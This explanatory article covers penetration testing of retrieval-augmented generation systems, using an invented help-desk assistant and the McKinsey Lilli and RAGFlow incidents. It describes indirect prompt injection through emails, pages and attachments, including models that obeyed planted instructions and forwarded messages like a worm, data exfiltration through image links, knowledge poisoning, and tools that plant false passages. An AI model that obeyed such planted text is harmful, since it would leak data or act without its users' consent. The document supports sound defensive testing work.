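# Penetration testing of retrieval-augmented generation systems, and the injection paths that static controls miss

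## How a RAG system works and where an attacker can write to it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a store of documents. A program searches the store for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Companies use RAG because a model's training data does not include their internal documents, and because editing a document costs far less than retraining a model. RAG also creates a security problem, because anyone who can add text to the store gains some influence over the answers, even without direct access to the model. A penetration test, which is an authorised attack on a running system within agreed limits, is one way to find out how far that influence extends.

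Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They joined a text-generating model of 400 million parameters to an index of Wikipedia and showed that replacing the index updated what the system could answer. Being able to update answers this way is the main commercial attraction of RAG, but it also means that anyone with write access to the documents can change the answers.

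In a hypothetical example, a company runs a help-desk assistant for its staff. The assistant retrieves information from the intranet, the support ticket archive and a shared mailbox for inbound email. The 40,000 documents in these sources are its corpus, the full set it can retrieve from. The assistant can also send messages to employees and outside addresses.

### From a document to an answer

When an employee asks a RAG system why the company's remote-access software rejects her after a password change, most of the work behind the answer has already been done. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides the RAG pipeline, the chain from documents to answer, into an offline phase that builds the index and a live phase that handles the question. A hostile email may sit in the index for months before a question retrieves it.

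In the offline phase, a parser first turns every web page, ticket, email and attachment into plain text. This text can differ from what a person sees on the page, and some attacks rely on that difference. The pipeline then cuts the text into chunks, which it indexes and fetches as single units. Lewis and colleagues cut each Wikipedia article into separate 100-word chunks, making 21 million in total. Chunking can separate text from information about its source, which matters for security. For example, the third paragraph of an email becomes its own chunk, while the sender's name stays in the first chunk unless the developers attach it to every chunk.

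Next, a small model computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. When the employee's question arrives, the pipeline computes an embedding for that too, and ranks the chunks by how well the two lists match. In the design of Lewis and colleagues, if d(z) is the embedding of chunk z and q(x) the embedding of question x, the probability of fetching the chunk is

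p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x)),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The formula has no term for who wrote the chunk or whether it is true. Many later systems add filters and a second round of ranking, but similarity of meaning remains the usual starting point.

The pipeline passes only the K highest-ranked chunks, the top-K, to the model. For the help desk, K is 5, so the chunks come from at most five of the 40,000 documents, or one in 8,000. Planted text therefore has to outrank a great deal of legitimate text before the model receives it. Attackers have methods for doing this, covered in the discussion of retrieval. If a planted chunk gets through, it makes up a fifth of the evidence.

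Then comes prompt assembly. The pipeline joins the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the five chunks and the employee's question into one text. Lewis and colleagues described their own version of this step in two words, "simply concatenate", though they did it differently from most present systems. In one of their two designs the model processed the question with each passage separately, and the system then added up the results, weighted by retrieval score:

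p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z), summed over the top-K passages z, with y the answer.

A bad passage could affect the sum only through its own term. In the help desk's pipeline, however, all five chunks share a prompt, so a sentence in one can change how the model treats the other four. Palanisamy and colleagues regard this step as a neglected weak point. Prompt space is limited, so the order of the chunks and where the pipeline cuts them off can exclude good evidence.

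Finally, the model generates its answer. If it has tools, its output may also include a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, such as "send this message to this address". An ordinary program outside the model carries out the request, and a company can set firm limits on recipients or content in that program.

### Instructions and data in one stream

To generate text, the model takes in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and repeatedly computes a likely next token from everything before it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

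David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers can put markers around retrieved text, and model makers can train a model to give the developer's instructions priority. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but in David C's view they add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever close the hole completely. Some future kind of model could prove him wrong, but a tester has to work with the models that companies run today.

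This design makes indirect prompt injection possible, an attack in which instructions reach the model through content it reads rather than through the user's message. The broader term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when it mostly meant a user typing something hostile into a chat window. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointing out that the attacker need not be the user. An attacker can write instructions into a page or document that somebody else's model is likely to retrieve when that person asks an innocent question.

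To show that this worked, they built mock applications on OpenAI models of the time, gave them tools for web search, email, an address book and memory, and fed them prepared content. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in web pages opened on their own machine. The planted instructions steered the models. Some prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them worked when they came from a page, and in most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the session. One mock application, an email assistant, closely resembles the help desk. It processed a hostile message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded it to them, so the injection spread like a computer worm.

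Injections into a code-completion tool were less effective. They were fragile and lost much of their effect inside larger programs. All of these attacks were demonstrations on models from 2023, and they don't measure how often such an attack would succeed now. The underlying argument is less dated than the experiments, because current models still take instructions and data in one stream.

Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, where a search retrieves text the attacker has planted, from active delivery, where the attacker sends the text in. The help desk's mailbox allows both, because an outsider can send an email that the system indexes and later retrieves when someone asks a related question.

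A planted chunk need not contain an instruction. It might give a false telephone number for the IT department, which the model would then repeat as fact. Researchers usually call this knowledge poisoning. It enters the system by the same route as indirect prompt injection, but a defence that looks for commands in retrieved text will not detect it.

### Who can write to the help desk's corpus

Any estimate of the risk starts from a list of writers. For the invented help desk it looks like this:

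| Source | Who can write to it directly | Whose words arrive second-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Intranet | Employees and contractors with editing rights | Suppliers and other outside authors whose text staff paste into pages |
| Support tickets | All employees, support staff, and customers through a web form | Anyone whose email, screenshot or log file a colleague attaches |
| Inbound email | Anyone who knows the address | Authors of forwarded threads, newsletters and attachments |

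Companies tend to forget the right-hand column. Permission settings record which accounts can save a page, but not who wrote the text. For example, a support agent might copy a customer's email into a ticket, and a colleague might later move the useful part to an intranet page of known problems. The text would then have moved from the least trusted source to the most trusted one, and everyone who handled it would have had permission to do so.

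The assistant may also write to the ticket archive, if the company files its replies there. An answer that an attacker has influenced then becomes a document that the pipeline can fetch later. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated a simple case in 2023, in which a mock assistant stored injected text in its long-term memory and, after a reset, followed the same instructions again when the user asked it to consult that memory.

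David C relays a rule of thumb from an online discussion between two developers that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the least trusted writer sets the level of risk for the whole prompt. If even one of the help desk's five chunks comes from a stranger's email, the assistant should lose the ability to send messages on a colleague's behalf while it handles that question. This is a severe restriction, and a company that bought the assistant to send messages may object to it.

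An injection path is the full route from a place where an attacker can write text to an effect the attacker wants, and every step must succeed. The pipeline must index the stranger's email, a chunk of it must rank among the top five for a question that an employee really asks, the model must act on that chunk, and the surrounding program must send the resulting message. A help desk that accepts email from anyone may therefore have no working path, if the attacker needs a message sent to an outside address and the sending program refuses all of them. A help desk with strict editing rights may still have one, if an authorized editor pastes in a paragraph that the attacker wrote.

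Most published attack studies target the start of this route. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 studies, 64 of them mainly about attacks. In 42 of the 64, the attacker plants material before retrieval. Five manipulate the retrieval step and one exploits the assembled context. The other 16 try to extract private content from the corpus, which an ordinary user can often attempt by asking questions, without writing to the corpus. Only 4 of the 56 defence studies work mainly at the point where the 42 planting attacks begin. Xu and colleagues classify each attack by the first point where it intervenes, so a study that plants an instruction in the corpus for the model to follow later counts as planting. The counts also reflect what researchers have chosen to study, which may differ from what criminals do. Even so, defence research is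 sparse at the stage where outsiders get in, with about one study for every ten on attacks.

### Reviews, scans and attacks

A company can buy several kinds of assessment to find out whether its help desk has a working injection path, but the security industry uses their names loosely. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses clearer terms. It separates examination, in which assessors inspect documents, settings and logs, from testing, in which they run the system and compare what it does with what it should do.

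A configuration review is a form of examination in which the reviewer reads the static controls and checks them against a standard or a design, without attacking the system. Static controls are protections fixed before use, such as permissions, allow-lists, filter rules and the wording of the system prompt. At the help desk, the reviewer might confirm that contractors cannot edit the intranet's security pages.

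A vulnerability scan automatically tests a system for a list of known weaknesses. NIST warns that scanners mostly find "surface" vulnerabilities, which exist in isolation, and that several low-risk weaknesses can combine into a serious one that no scanner reports. The nearest equivalent for a RAG system is a tool that sends a stored list of injection attempts and flags suspicious replies.

A penetration test targets weaknesses in combination, and NIST considers it the more reliable way to judge them in aggregate. At the help desk, a tester might send a harmless marked email from outside the company, then ask the assistant an employee's typical questions and check whether it sends a message it should not. NIST's distinction between external and internal testing matches the table of writers fairly well for a RAG system. An external test could start from the position of a stranger with an email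 account, and an internal test from that of a contractor with editing rights.

Red teaming is the loosest of these terms. In traditional security, it means imitating a particular adversary in pursuit of a goal, often without warning the defenders, so that the exercise tests people as well as software. NIST describes a similar practice, covert testing, which is done with senior management's approval but without the IT staff's knowledge. Its aim is to see how much damage an intruder could do, not to find every weakness. People who work on AI use "red teaming" for almost any effort to make a model misbehave, from a months-long campaign to an afternoon of trying prompts in a chat window.

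In practice these activities overlap. Penetration testers usually begin with scans, as NIST notes, and read configuration files to choose targets. Some suppliers run a fixed list of prompts and sell the result as a penetration test or a red-team exercise. A report's title is therefore a poor guide to its contents, and it is better to ask where the attack text entered the system. If the testers only typed into the help desk's chat window, they never tried to get their own document through parsing, chunking and ranking, and the mailbox remains untested.

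Testing is not always better than examination. Testers work against a deadline and avoid techniques that might break the system, while real attackers have neither limit. NIST therefore expects testing to find fewer weaknesses in policy and configuration than examination does.

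## What a configuration review examines and what it can settle

To review the help desk, a reviewer needs a list of every setting that controls who may read, write or send something, and what each setting should be according to a published standard or the company's own design. The list is longer than for an ordinary web application because the pipeline keeps a second copy of the company's documents, as chunks and embeddings, with its own permissions.

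### The settings, one at a time

A configuration review naturally starts with access to the document store and to the vector database, which holds the embeddings and searches them. The reviewer lists every account that can read or write either one, and checks that the database requires a login and that only the pipeline's own servers can reach it over the network. Default settings can leave the database exposed. Before versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10, the open-source vector database Milvus opened network port 9091 by default. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, rates the resulting login bypass 9.8 out of 10 for severity in *CVE-2026-26190* (2026). A reviewer with a list of open ports could have questioned port 9091 before anybody published the flaw.

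If several customers (tenants) share a system, the reviewer also checks what keeps their data apart. Some developers give each tenant a separate database. Others put all the chunks in one index, label each with its tenant and add a filter to every query. An engineer's blog post, *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (tianpan.co, 2026), says the partitions in common vector databases work "by convention", since they depend on each query including the filter. The post treats row-level security the same way, which seems too harsh, because there the database itself applies the rule. The warning is fair for the filter design, because a reviewer may confirm that the main search function adds the filter and never hear of a second search function that someone wrote for a monthly report.

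Permissions copied from source documents go out of date. When the pipeline indexes an intranet page, it must either copy the list of people who may read the page or look that list up again for every question. Suppose it copies the lists every Sunday night. If the personnel department restricts a page on Monday, people who have lost access can still retrieve its chunks for six days. The reviewer can find the refresh interval in the settings. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes security guidance, also recommends a live check in its AI Exchange's *AI security testing*. Testers restrict or delete a source document and confirm that the change reaches the index and any cache of earlier results.

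Programs use service accounts to log in to other programs. The help desk needs one account to read documents and another to send messages, and the reviewer compares each account's permissions with what its job requires. HackerDNA, a company that sells security training, gives the example in its guide *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* of a read-only feature whose account can also change and delete records. HackerDNA calls excessive access behind a tool the most common pattern in real deployments but gives no figures.

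A reviewer can easily check whether stored data is encrypted. Encryption protects the data if a disk or backup is stolen, but not from someone who queries the running database with a valid login, because the database decrypts the data for them. The reviewer should also confirm that embeddings get the same protection as the text, because an attacker can recover a good deal of the original wording from them. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers with access to the vector database to attempt this recovery.

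Outbound network rules set which addresses the pipeline's servers may contact. They matter a great deal for injection because an assistant is in danger when it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The help desk has all three. HackerDNA notes that removing any one closes the high-impact path, and that a design review is the place to ask about it. The reviewer also has to look for outbound routes that the server rules don't cover. If the chat window automatically loads images from web addresses in an answer, the request comes from the employee's browser, so a firewall around the server has no effect on it.

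The reviewer records where each filter sits, what it checks for and what happens when it finds a match. A company may well filter the chat box but forget the mailbox, and the review will show that gap. The settings show much less about how well a filter works against someone who keeps rewriting a text until it passes.

The reviewer checks the system prompt for secrets and for rules that exist nowhere else. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, says developers should assume that users can discover the system prompt, keep passwords out of it and never rely on it alone to control who may do what. If only a sentence in the system prompt stops the help desk from revealing salaries, the reviewer can report a missing control without running a test. The reviewer also asks who can edit the prompt, which mattered in the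 McKinsey case below.

Checking software versions is the most mechanical part of the review. The reviewer compares each component's version with public records of known flaws, which have catalogue numbers beginning with CVE. For example, *CVE-2025-64513* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in Milvus versions before 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 that let an attacker without a login gain full administrative access. An attacker with that access can read, change or delete the data without having to fool a language model.

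### Why a review can prove more than a test

Unlike a test, which covers a sample, a review can cover every setting. If the company has 500 employees, its 40,000 documents make 20 million employee-document pairs. A script can compare the reader lists in the index with those in the source systems for every pair, and repeat the check after every change with almost no extra work. A tester who asks 1,000 questions sees at most 5,000 retrieved chunks, many of them repeats. The script also gives the same result each time it runs on the same data, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently when asked again.

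A reviewer can sometimes show that an action is impossible, which no number of failed attacks can do. For the most damaging actions, this is the best assurance a company can get. Suppose the payroll system releases records only to holders of a valid credential, and the reviewer finds that the assistant's service accounts have no payroll access and that no payroll credential is stored anywhere the assistant can read. Then no injected instruction can make the assistant fetch a record from the payroll system. This conclusion doesn't depend on the model or the attacker's skill, so it still holds after the supplier replaces the model.

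But the argument holds only if the inventory of credentials is complete and the payroll system enforces its own rule. A login bypass in that system, like the one in Milvus, would invalidate the argument. The conclusion also doesn't cover payroll data stored outside the payroll system. If a manager once attached a salary spreadsheet to a support ticket, the assistant can fetch the figures from the ticket archive with a permission that the reviewer correctly approved.

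### A permission as configured and as enforced

A permission setting records what a system should allow, but actual access depends on the software that applies the setting and on whose identity that software checks.

In a hypothetical company, the personnel department keeps a plan to close the Leeds office in an intranet folder that only its own staff may open. The help desk's assistant uses one service account to index the intranet and run every search. The account can read all folders because personnel staff also want answers from their own pages. A technician asks the assistant whether the printers in Leeds are due for replacement. The closure plan mentions the equipment there, so a chunk of it ranks third in the search results, and the assistant tells her that the printers will be removed when the office closes in March.

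There was no attacker, and every permission matched the design. The folder was open only to personnel staff, the technician was not among them, and an administrator had approved the service account's access. But the intranet never received the technician's identity, so it checked only the service account's permissions. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A reviewer can find the problem by asking whose identity each search runs under. The answer is usually in the code or the design documents, so a reviewer who reads only the permission tables will miss it.

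A test with two accounts exposes the fault directly. Account A belongs to the personnel group and account B does not.

1. The tester puts a canary document, a harmless marked document, in the restricted folder. It contains an invented fact, such as the budget of a project that does not exist. The pipeline then indexes it in the normal way.
2. The tester logs in as A and asks a question that only the canary document can answer.
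3. The tester logs in as B and asks the same question.
4. Each time, the tester reads the log of retrieved chunks as well as the answer.

| Canary chunk retrieved for A | Canary chunk retrieved for B | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The pipeline enforced the restriction in this case |
| Yes | Yes | The pipeline does not enforce the restriction |
| No | No | Nothing yet: the pipeline may never have indexed the document |
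| No | Yes | The pipeline has probably confused identities or groups |

Account A is a control. Without it, a tester could mistake a broken index for good security. The tester needs the log because the model may retrieve the chunk but leave it out of the answer. OWASP AI Exchange counts that as a failure, since the text has already crossed the boundary that the permission should protect. It recommends querying the index directly with different users' credentials, which removes the model from the test. To measure how long an outdated permission stays in effect, the tester can then remove A from the personnel group and repeat the question until the chunk disappears.

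One run of the two-account test covers one folder and one route. The tester does not need to repeat it for all 20 million pairs, because the script from the review can compare the reader lists for every pair. The tester can then run the test once for each mechanism that is supposed to apply those lists: the intranet, the tickets and the mailbox, each through the chat window and any other interface.

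### Vector and embedding weaknesses in OWASP's lists

Companies often use OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, a ranking of security risks, as a checklist for reviews. The 2025 edition added a category for the vector database and the search around it. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists five risks: unauthorised access, leaks between groups that share a database, recovery of text from embeddings, poisoned data, and unwanted changes in the model's behaviour, such as a loss of empathy. A reviewer can check most of the recommended controls, which include a vector database that applies permissions itself, strict partitions between groups, validation of incoming documents, and retrieval logs that nobody can alter.

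One of its scenarios describes a shared database in which one group's query retrieves another group's embeddings. The shared service account at the help desk causes the same kind of leak inside a single company.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project published *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) in August 2026. The category fell from eighth place to ninth. Invicti, which sells security scanners, describes the category's scope as unchanged in its article *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). HackerDNA's account suggests that the scope is wider than in the 2025 wording, covering any system where similarity search sits between a data source and the prompt, including an agent's long-term memory and caches that reuse answers to similar questions.

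The 2026 entry also covers a subtler leak, which a two-account test can miss. As HackerDNA explains, many systems search the whole index first and apply access control to the results. Suppose the help desk picks the five best chunks for a question and then removes those the asker may not read. Account B asks about closing the Leeds office and gets one source instead of the usual five. A question about closing the York office returns all five. B has read nothing forbidden but now has reason to suspect that restricted documents about Leeds exist. Relevance scores and response times can reveal similar hints. Checking permissions before ranking restores the full five sources, though it may not remove every difference in timing. A tester has to compare result counts and delays across many questions to find such leaks, while a reviewer can ask whether the program filters before or after it searches.

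A drop of one place is weak evidence of how dangerous these weaknesses are to a particular company. The ranking is based 75 percent on a community vote and 25 percent on incident records. Invicti reports that OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639. Such databases mainly list flaws in widely used products. A badly designed service account at one company would rarely get an entry, so the incident data probably understate this kind of failure.

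### Lilli and RAGFlow

Two cases from 2026 involved flaws that had little to do with language models. The better known case concerned Lilli, an internal assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. The fullest account is *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* by CodeWall, the start-up that found the flaws and sells automated attack software. CodeWall reports that on 28 February 2026 its AI agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, the addresses through which programs communicate with the platform, and that 22 of them required no login.

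One of the 22 wrote users' searches to a database. Requests arrived in JSON, a format that pairs each value with a field name. The developers had protected the values with parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, but the program copied the field names straight into the database command. The agent used error messages to work out the structure of the command, and after fifteen attempts it began to receive live data. CodeWall says the exposed material included 46.5 million chat messages and 3.68 million document chunks, which it describes as the entire knowledge base behind the assistant. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, and CodeWall claims that an attacker could have rewritten them.

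The scale of the incident is in doubt. Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), judges the flaw credible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of its figures, which may be row counts inferred from the database's own records. He also thinks CodeWall blurs the difference between data its agent could have reached, data it read and data it copied. McKinsey said that it fixed the problems within hours, and that an outside forensic investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. Both accounts could be true if most of the 3.68 million chunks were accessible but nobody opened them. Kiledjian also found no confirmation that McKinsey's disclosure policy covered the live platform, so it is uncertain whether this counts as a penetration test, which requires authorisation.

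A configuration review could have found the missing logins. Reviews are good at complete checks, such as comparing about 200 endpoints with the list of those that require authentication. Adding the logins would have kept strangers out, although any of the 43,000 employees might still have logged in and exploited the flaw. A reviewer could also have objected to the application account having write access to the system prompts.

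The flaw in the field names was harder to spot. CodeWall reports that OWASP's scanner ZAP failed to flag it and that McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing in over two years. Developers filling in a checklist might well have said honestly that they used parameterised queries. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, points out that parameters protect values but do not protect table and column names in the same way. Finding this flaw took either a review of how the code builds database commands or a tester who altered the field names as well as the values.

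RAGFlow is an open-source program for building RAG systems. *CVE-2026-28797* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in versions up to 0.24.0. Users could write templates, which are texts with blanks for the program to fill in, and RAGFlow processed them without isolating them from the rest of the server. Any logged-in user could therefore run operating-system commands on the server. An attacker who can do this may be able to read the whole corpus, whatever filters the search function applies. The Russian security magazine Xakep found that a test installation let anyone register by default, without confirming an email address. Where a company had kept that default, any stranger who could reach the registration page could have created an account and exploited the flaw.

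A version check could not have found the flaw before 3 April 2026, when it became public. From that day a check would have identified every affected installation, but no patch was available yet, so a company had to restrict access or stop using the affected components. On 29 May, OSV's *CVE-2026-45312* (2026) disclosed a second template flaw in the same versions, in RAGFlow's prompt-generation code. A company that had checked version 0.24.0 the day before would have learned only of the April flaw. Before publication, someone could find either flaw only by reading the code or attacking the template features. A configuration reviewer who knew of neither flaw could still have noticed the open registration and had it switched off. Both flaws would have remained, but people without an account could not have reached them.

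## How a RAG penetration test is planned and carried out

Testers need written permission before they attack the help desk, since much of what they plan to do would otherwise be illegal. The permission lists the systems, accounts and dates covered, and names someone who can stop the test at any hour. The company may also need consent from the firms that host its mailbox and supply its language model.

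A RAG test needs some limits that an ordinary web test does not. Planted text stays in the corpus, where the pipeline may fetch it for an employee who doesn't know about the test, so every planted document has to be harmless even if someone believes it. If the testers plant a false phone number for the IT department, calls to it should reach a tester. Test messages should go only to mailboxes that the testers control. The test agreement should also cover the logs, because they contain other people's questions.

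### Sources, writers and attackers

Testers begin planning by mapping the system. OWASP AI Exchange calls for testers to list every source that feeds the index, the steps that split and embed documents, the search and ranking programs, and the rules on who may fetch which chunks. For the help desk, the table of writers already covers the sources. The testers add the identity each program runs under and the tools the model can call, then trace the path from each source to each tool. They should also ask the support staff how text moves between the sources, because a design document may not show this.

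Before attacking, the testers check that the controls work in ordinary use. For example, they might openly ask the assistant to send a message to an outside address and confirm that the sending program blocks it. AI Exchange recommends this step because otherwise the testers can't tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked.

The company then chooses which attackers the testers should imitate. An outsider can put text into the mailbox but can't question the assistant or read its answers, so they have to guess what employees will ask and get no feedback unless the attack sends something back. A customer with access to the ticket form is in much the same position, but also sees the support staff's replies. An employee can edit a page, ask a question, read the answer and revise the page, which makes them a far stronger attacker. However, the company has only 500 employees, while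 anyone can send it an email.

Testers usually plant text as an attacker would, then ask questions as an ordinary employee would. They should plant the text using only the access the attacker would have. A tester who writes an outsider's text straight into the vector database skips the mailbox filter and the parser, either of which might have stopped it.

### A test plan for the help desk

From the map, the testers can write a plan with one row for each injection path:

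| Where the text enters | Expected control | Observation that counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Email from an outsider, with an instruction to send a message out | The sending program refuses outside recipients | The testers' outside mailbox receives the message |
| Email from an outsider, with an instruction to show an image from a web address | The chat window does not load outside images | The testers' web server receives a request from the employee's browser |
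| Email attachment with text that a human reader cannot see | The parser drops the hidden text or flags the file | A marker from the hidden text appears in a chunk that the pipeline gives to the model |
| Ticket from a customer, with a false IT telephone number | The assistant takes contact details only from the intranet | The assistant gives an employee the false number |
| Customer's text that a support agent copies to the intranet | An editor checks the page, and the chunk keeps a label with its original source | The assistant presents the customer's text as company guidance |
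| Intranet page edited by a contractor, with an instruction to message a colleague | The assistant asks the user before it sends anything | A colleague's test account receives a message that no user approved |
| The assistant's own reply, filed in the ticket archive | The pipeline does not index the assistant's replies | A planted fact returns in a new session after the testers have deleted the original |

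Each planted text carries its own marker, such as an invented error code, so the testers can trace any later appearance of the marker to one row of the table. The controls in the middle column are the company's own design decisions. If the company has never decided whether to index the assistant's replies, the testers can report that before they plant anything.

### Test copy or live system

Testing a copy is safer than testing the live system, and the testers can reset the copy after each attempt. Most tools are designed to run on a copy. *VexRAG*, a free program that writes false passages into a retrieval index, comes with a warning never to run it against a production or shared index and to back up the database first.

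However, the copy has to resemble the real system. According to AI Exchange, it should have the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as production. The number of documents also matters, because almost any document can reach the top three or five results in a corpus of a few dozen, as the developers of *raginject*, another free tool for testing RAG pipelines, point out. A test copy with 50 documents would make the help desk look much easier to attack than the real system with 40,000. A full copy solves that problem but creates a second store of confidential documents, which needs the same protection as the first.

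For the help desk, a sensible compromise would be to run every attack that contains an instruction on a full-size copy of the system, with outgoing mail diverted to a test mailbox. The testers could then send a few canary documents without instructions through the live mailbox to check whether the live filter, parser and index handle them as the copy did.

### Planting and asking

For the first row of the plan, a tester emails the help desk from an outside account about remote-access software that rejects users after a password change. The email contains an invented error code and no instruction. The tester waits until the pipeline has indexed the email, then logs in as an employee and asks why the software rejects her new password. If the chunk with the error code ranks fourth in the search results, an outsider's text can reach the model.

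The tester then sends a second email with a harmless instruction added, such as a request to send a code word to the testers' outside mailbox. AI Exchange recommends confirming that the text surfaces through retrieval before testing whether the model acts on it. The tester has to check the rank again, because the added instruction changes the chunk's embedding and may push the chunk out of the top five.

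The test questions should be ones that employees really ask, in their own words, and old tickets are a good source. A question that mentions the planted error code would test very little. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART, a free framework that engineers can use to run such tests while they build a system. RAMPART's documentation, Microsoft's *XPIA*, applies the same rule by putting the attack in the planted content and keeping the user's question innocent. AI Exchange also recommends planting some documents that should rank poorly for the question, since a second round of ranking can bring up unexpected chunks.

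The tester repeats each question several times because the model's output varies. The number of repeats needed for a reliable success rate is a statistical question that belongs with the interpretation of results.

### Why testers need logs from every stage

For each attempt, testers need to record the text the parser produced, the chunks the search returned and their ranks, the complete prompt, the model's output with any tool calls, and what the sending program did. NCC Group's *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit* adds a log of every request the testing tool generates, which makes a successful attack easier to reproduce.

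If the employee gets a normal answer and no message arrives in the outside mailbox, the attack may have failed at any of several stages. The mailbox filter may have discarded the email, the parser may have dropped the instruction, or the index may have been out of date. The chunk may have ranked sixth, or the pipeline may have cut it off when assembling the prompt. The model may have ignored the instruction, or it may have requested the message and the sending program blocked it.

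A black-box tester, who sees only what a user sees, gets the same normal answer in all seven cases, though the company would draw very different conclusions from them. A slightly reworded email might succeed later if the chunk ranked sixth, but rewording will not help the attacker if the sending program blocked an outside recipient.

Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA)*, a demonstration of the company's red-teaming toolkit PyRIT, shows a similar result. The tool hides a false work history in a job applicant's CV, uploads the CV to a mock recruitment system and asks for the best candidate. In the published output, two copies of the doctored CV come first in the search, well ahead of the genuine ones, but the system gives both a match score of 0 and chooses somebody else. A tester who saw only the final decision would not know that the attack had reached the last step. To learn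 whether the hidden text caused the high ranking, the tester would still have to upload the original CV as a control.

If a test finds no sign of a successful attack, but RAMPART has access only to the assistant's replies and has observed no tool calls, it changes the verdict from "safe" to "undetermined". The assistant may have used a tool without RAMPART detecting it.

A black-box tester can still prove that an attack works. Promptfoo's *Indirect Web Pwn Strategy* describes a test in which the open-source tool serves a web page with hidden instructions and watches for requests to a tracked address. A request is firm evidence that data left the system, whatever the assistant replies. But if no request arrives, the tester still can't tell which of the seven explanations applies. A company that wants to know what a stranger could discover can start with a black-box test and give the testers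 the logs afterwards.

### Removal, report and retest

To remove planted text, the testers delete the email and search the index, caches, ticket archive and assistant's memory for every marker, because an employee may have forwarded the text or the assistant may have repeated it in a filed reply. Automatic removal helps but can fail. VexRAG's developers warn that an interrupted scan may leave false passages in the index. In PyRIT's recruitment demonstration, only one of the two doctored CVs matches the file the tool had just uploaded, so the other was probably left over from an earlier run.

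AI Exchange calls for the report to include reproduction steps and each attack's success rate, rather than a single pass or fail. It ranks findings by whether the attack crosses a boundary between users, whether it affects one document or a shared source, and what action it can trigger. It also treats an untested ingestion path as a finding, so if the testers ran out of time before testing attachments, the report should list attachments as an open risk.

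After the company fixes the vulnerabilities, the testers repeat the attacks that succeeded. They also ask ordinary questions, because a filter that blocks every email about passwords would pass the security test but leave the help desk unable to help with password problems. The saved attacks then serve as regression tests for later changes.

### What the tools automate

Several free tools automate parts of this work. They differ most in where they insert the attack text.

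The simplest method is to put an injected passage straight into a prompt. Nvidia's scanner garak combines an ordinary instruction, some surrounding text and the injection in a single prompt, then checks whether the reply contains a set phrase. Promptfoo's *How to red team RAG applications* explains how the tool can do much the same by filling a blank in the prompt. These tests are fast and useful for comparing system prompts, but they only measure how the model responds to hostile text and cannot show whether that text would reach the prompt in the first place.

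A tool that plants text in the store and then asks a question tests both whether the search retrieves the text and whether the model obeys it. *raginject* offers this as one of two methods, and reports the two results separately when it plants text. In its sample report, the search retrieved 19 of 52 planted documents and the model obeyed 11 of those 19. The attack therefore succeeded in 21 percent of all attempts, but in 58 percent of those where the text reached the model. *raginject* excludes the 33 unretrieved documents from its score because the model never received them. Counting them as "blocked" would imply that the pipeline had stopped 79 percent of attacks.

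Even a test that plants malicious text can bypass part of the ingestion route. VexRAG writes directly into the index, and *raginject*'s ready-made connectors write to the vector store, so neither tests the help desk's mailbox filter or parser. PyRIT's recruitment example uses the application's own upload page. Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA) Workflow* notes that a tester could replace the upload with an email, which would suit the help desk better.

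| Tool | Where the attack text enters | What the tool checks | What testers of the help desk must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | A single prompt | A set phrase in the reply | The whole route before the prompt |
| Promptfoo | A blank in the prompt, a generated document or a test web page | Signs of influence in the reply, or a request to a tracked address | Planting and removal of documents, and a connector that records retrieved chunks |
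| Microsoft's PyRIT | Any entry point that the tester connects | The reply, if the tester sets up scoring | Records of retrieval and checks on tools |
| Microsoft's RAMPART | A document store, mailbox or file system | Tool calls or words in the reply | Connectors to the assistant and its sources |
| *raginject* | A prompt or the document store | A marker in the answer and, separately, retrieval | The route through the mailbox and parser |
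| *VexRAG* | The index | Whether the answer is still correct | The route through the mailbox and parser |

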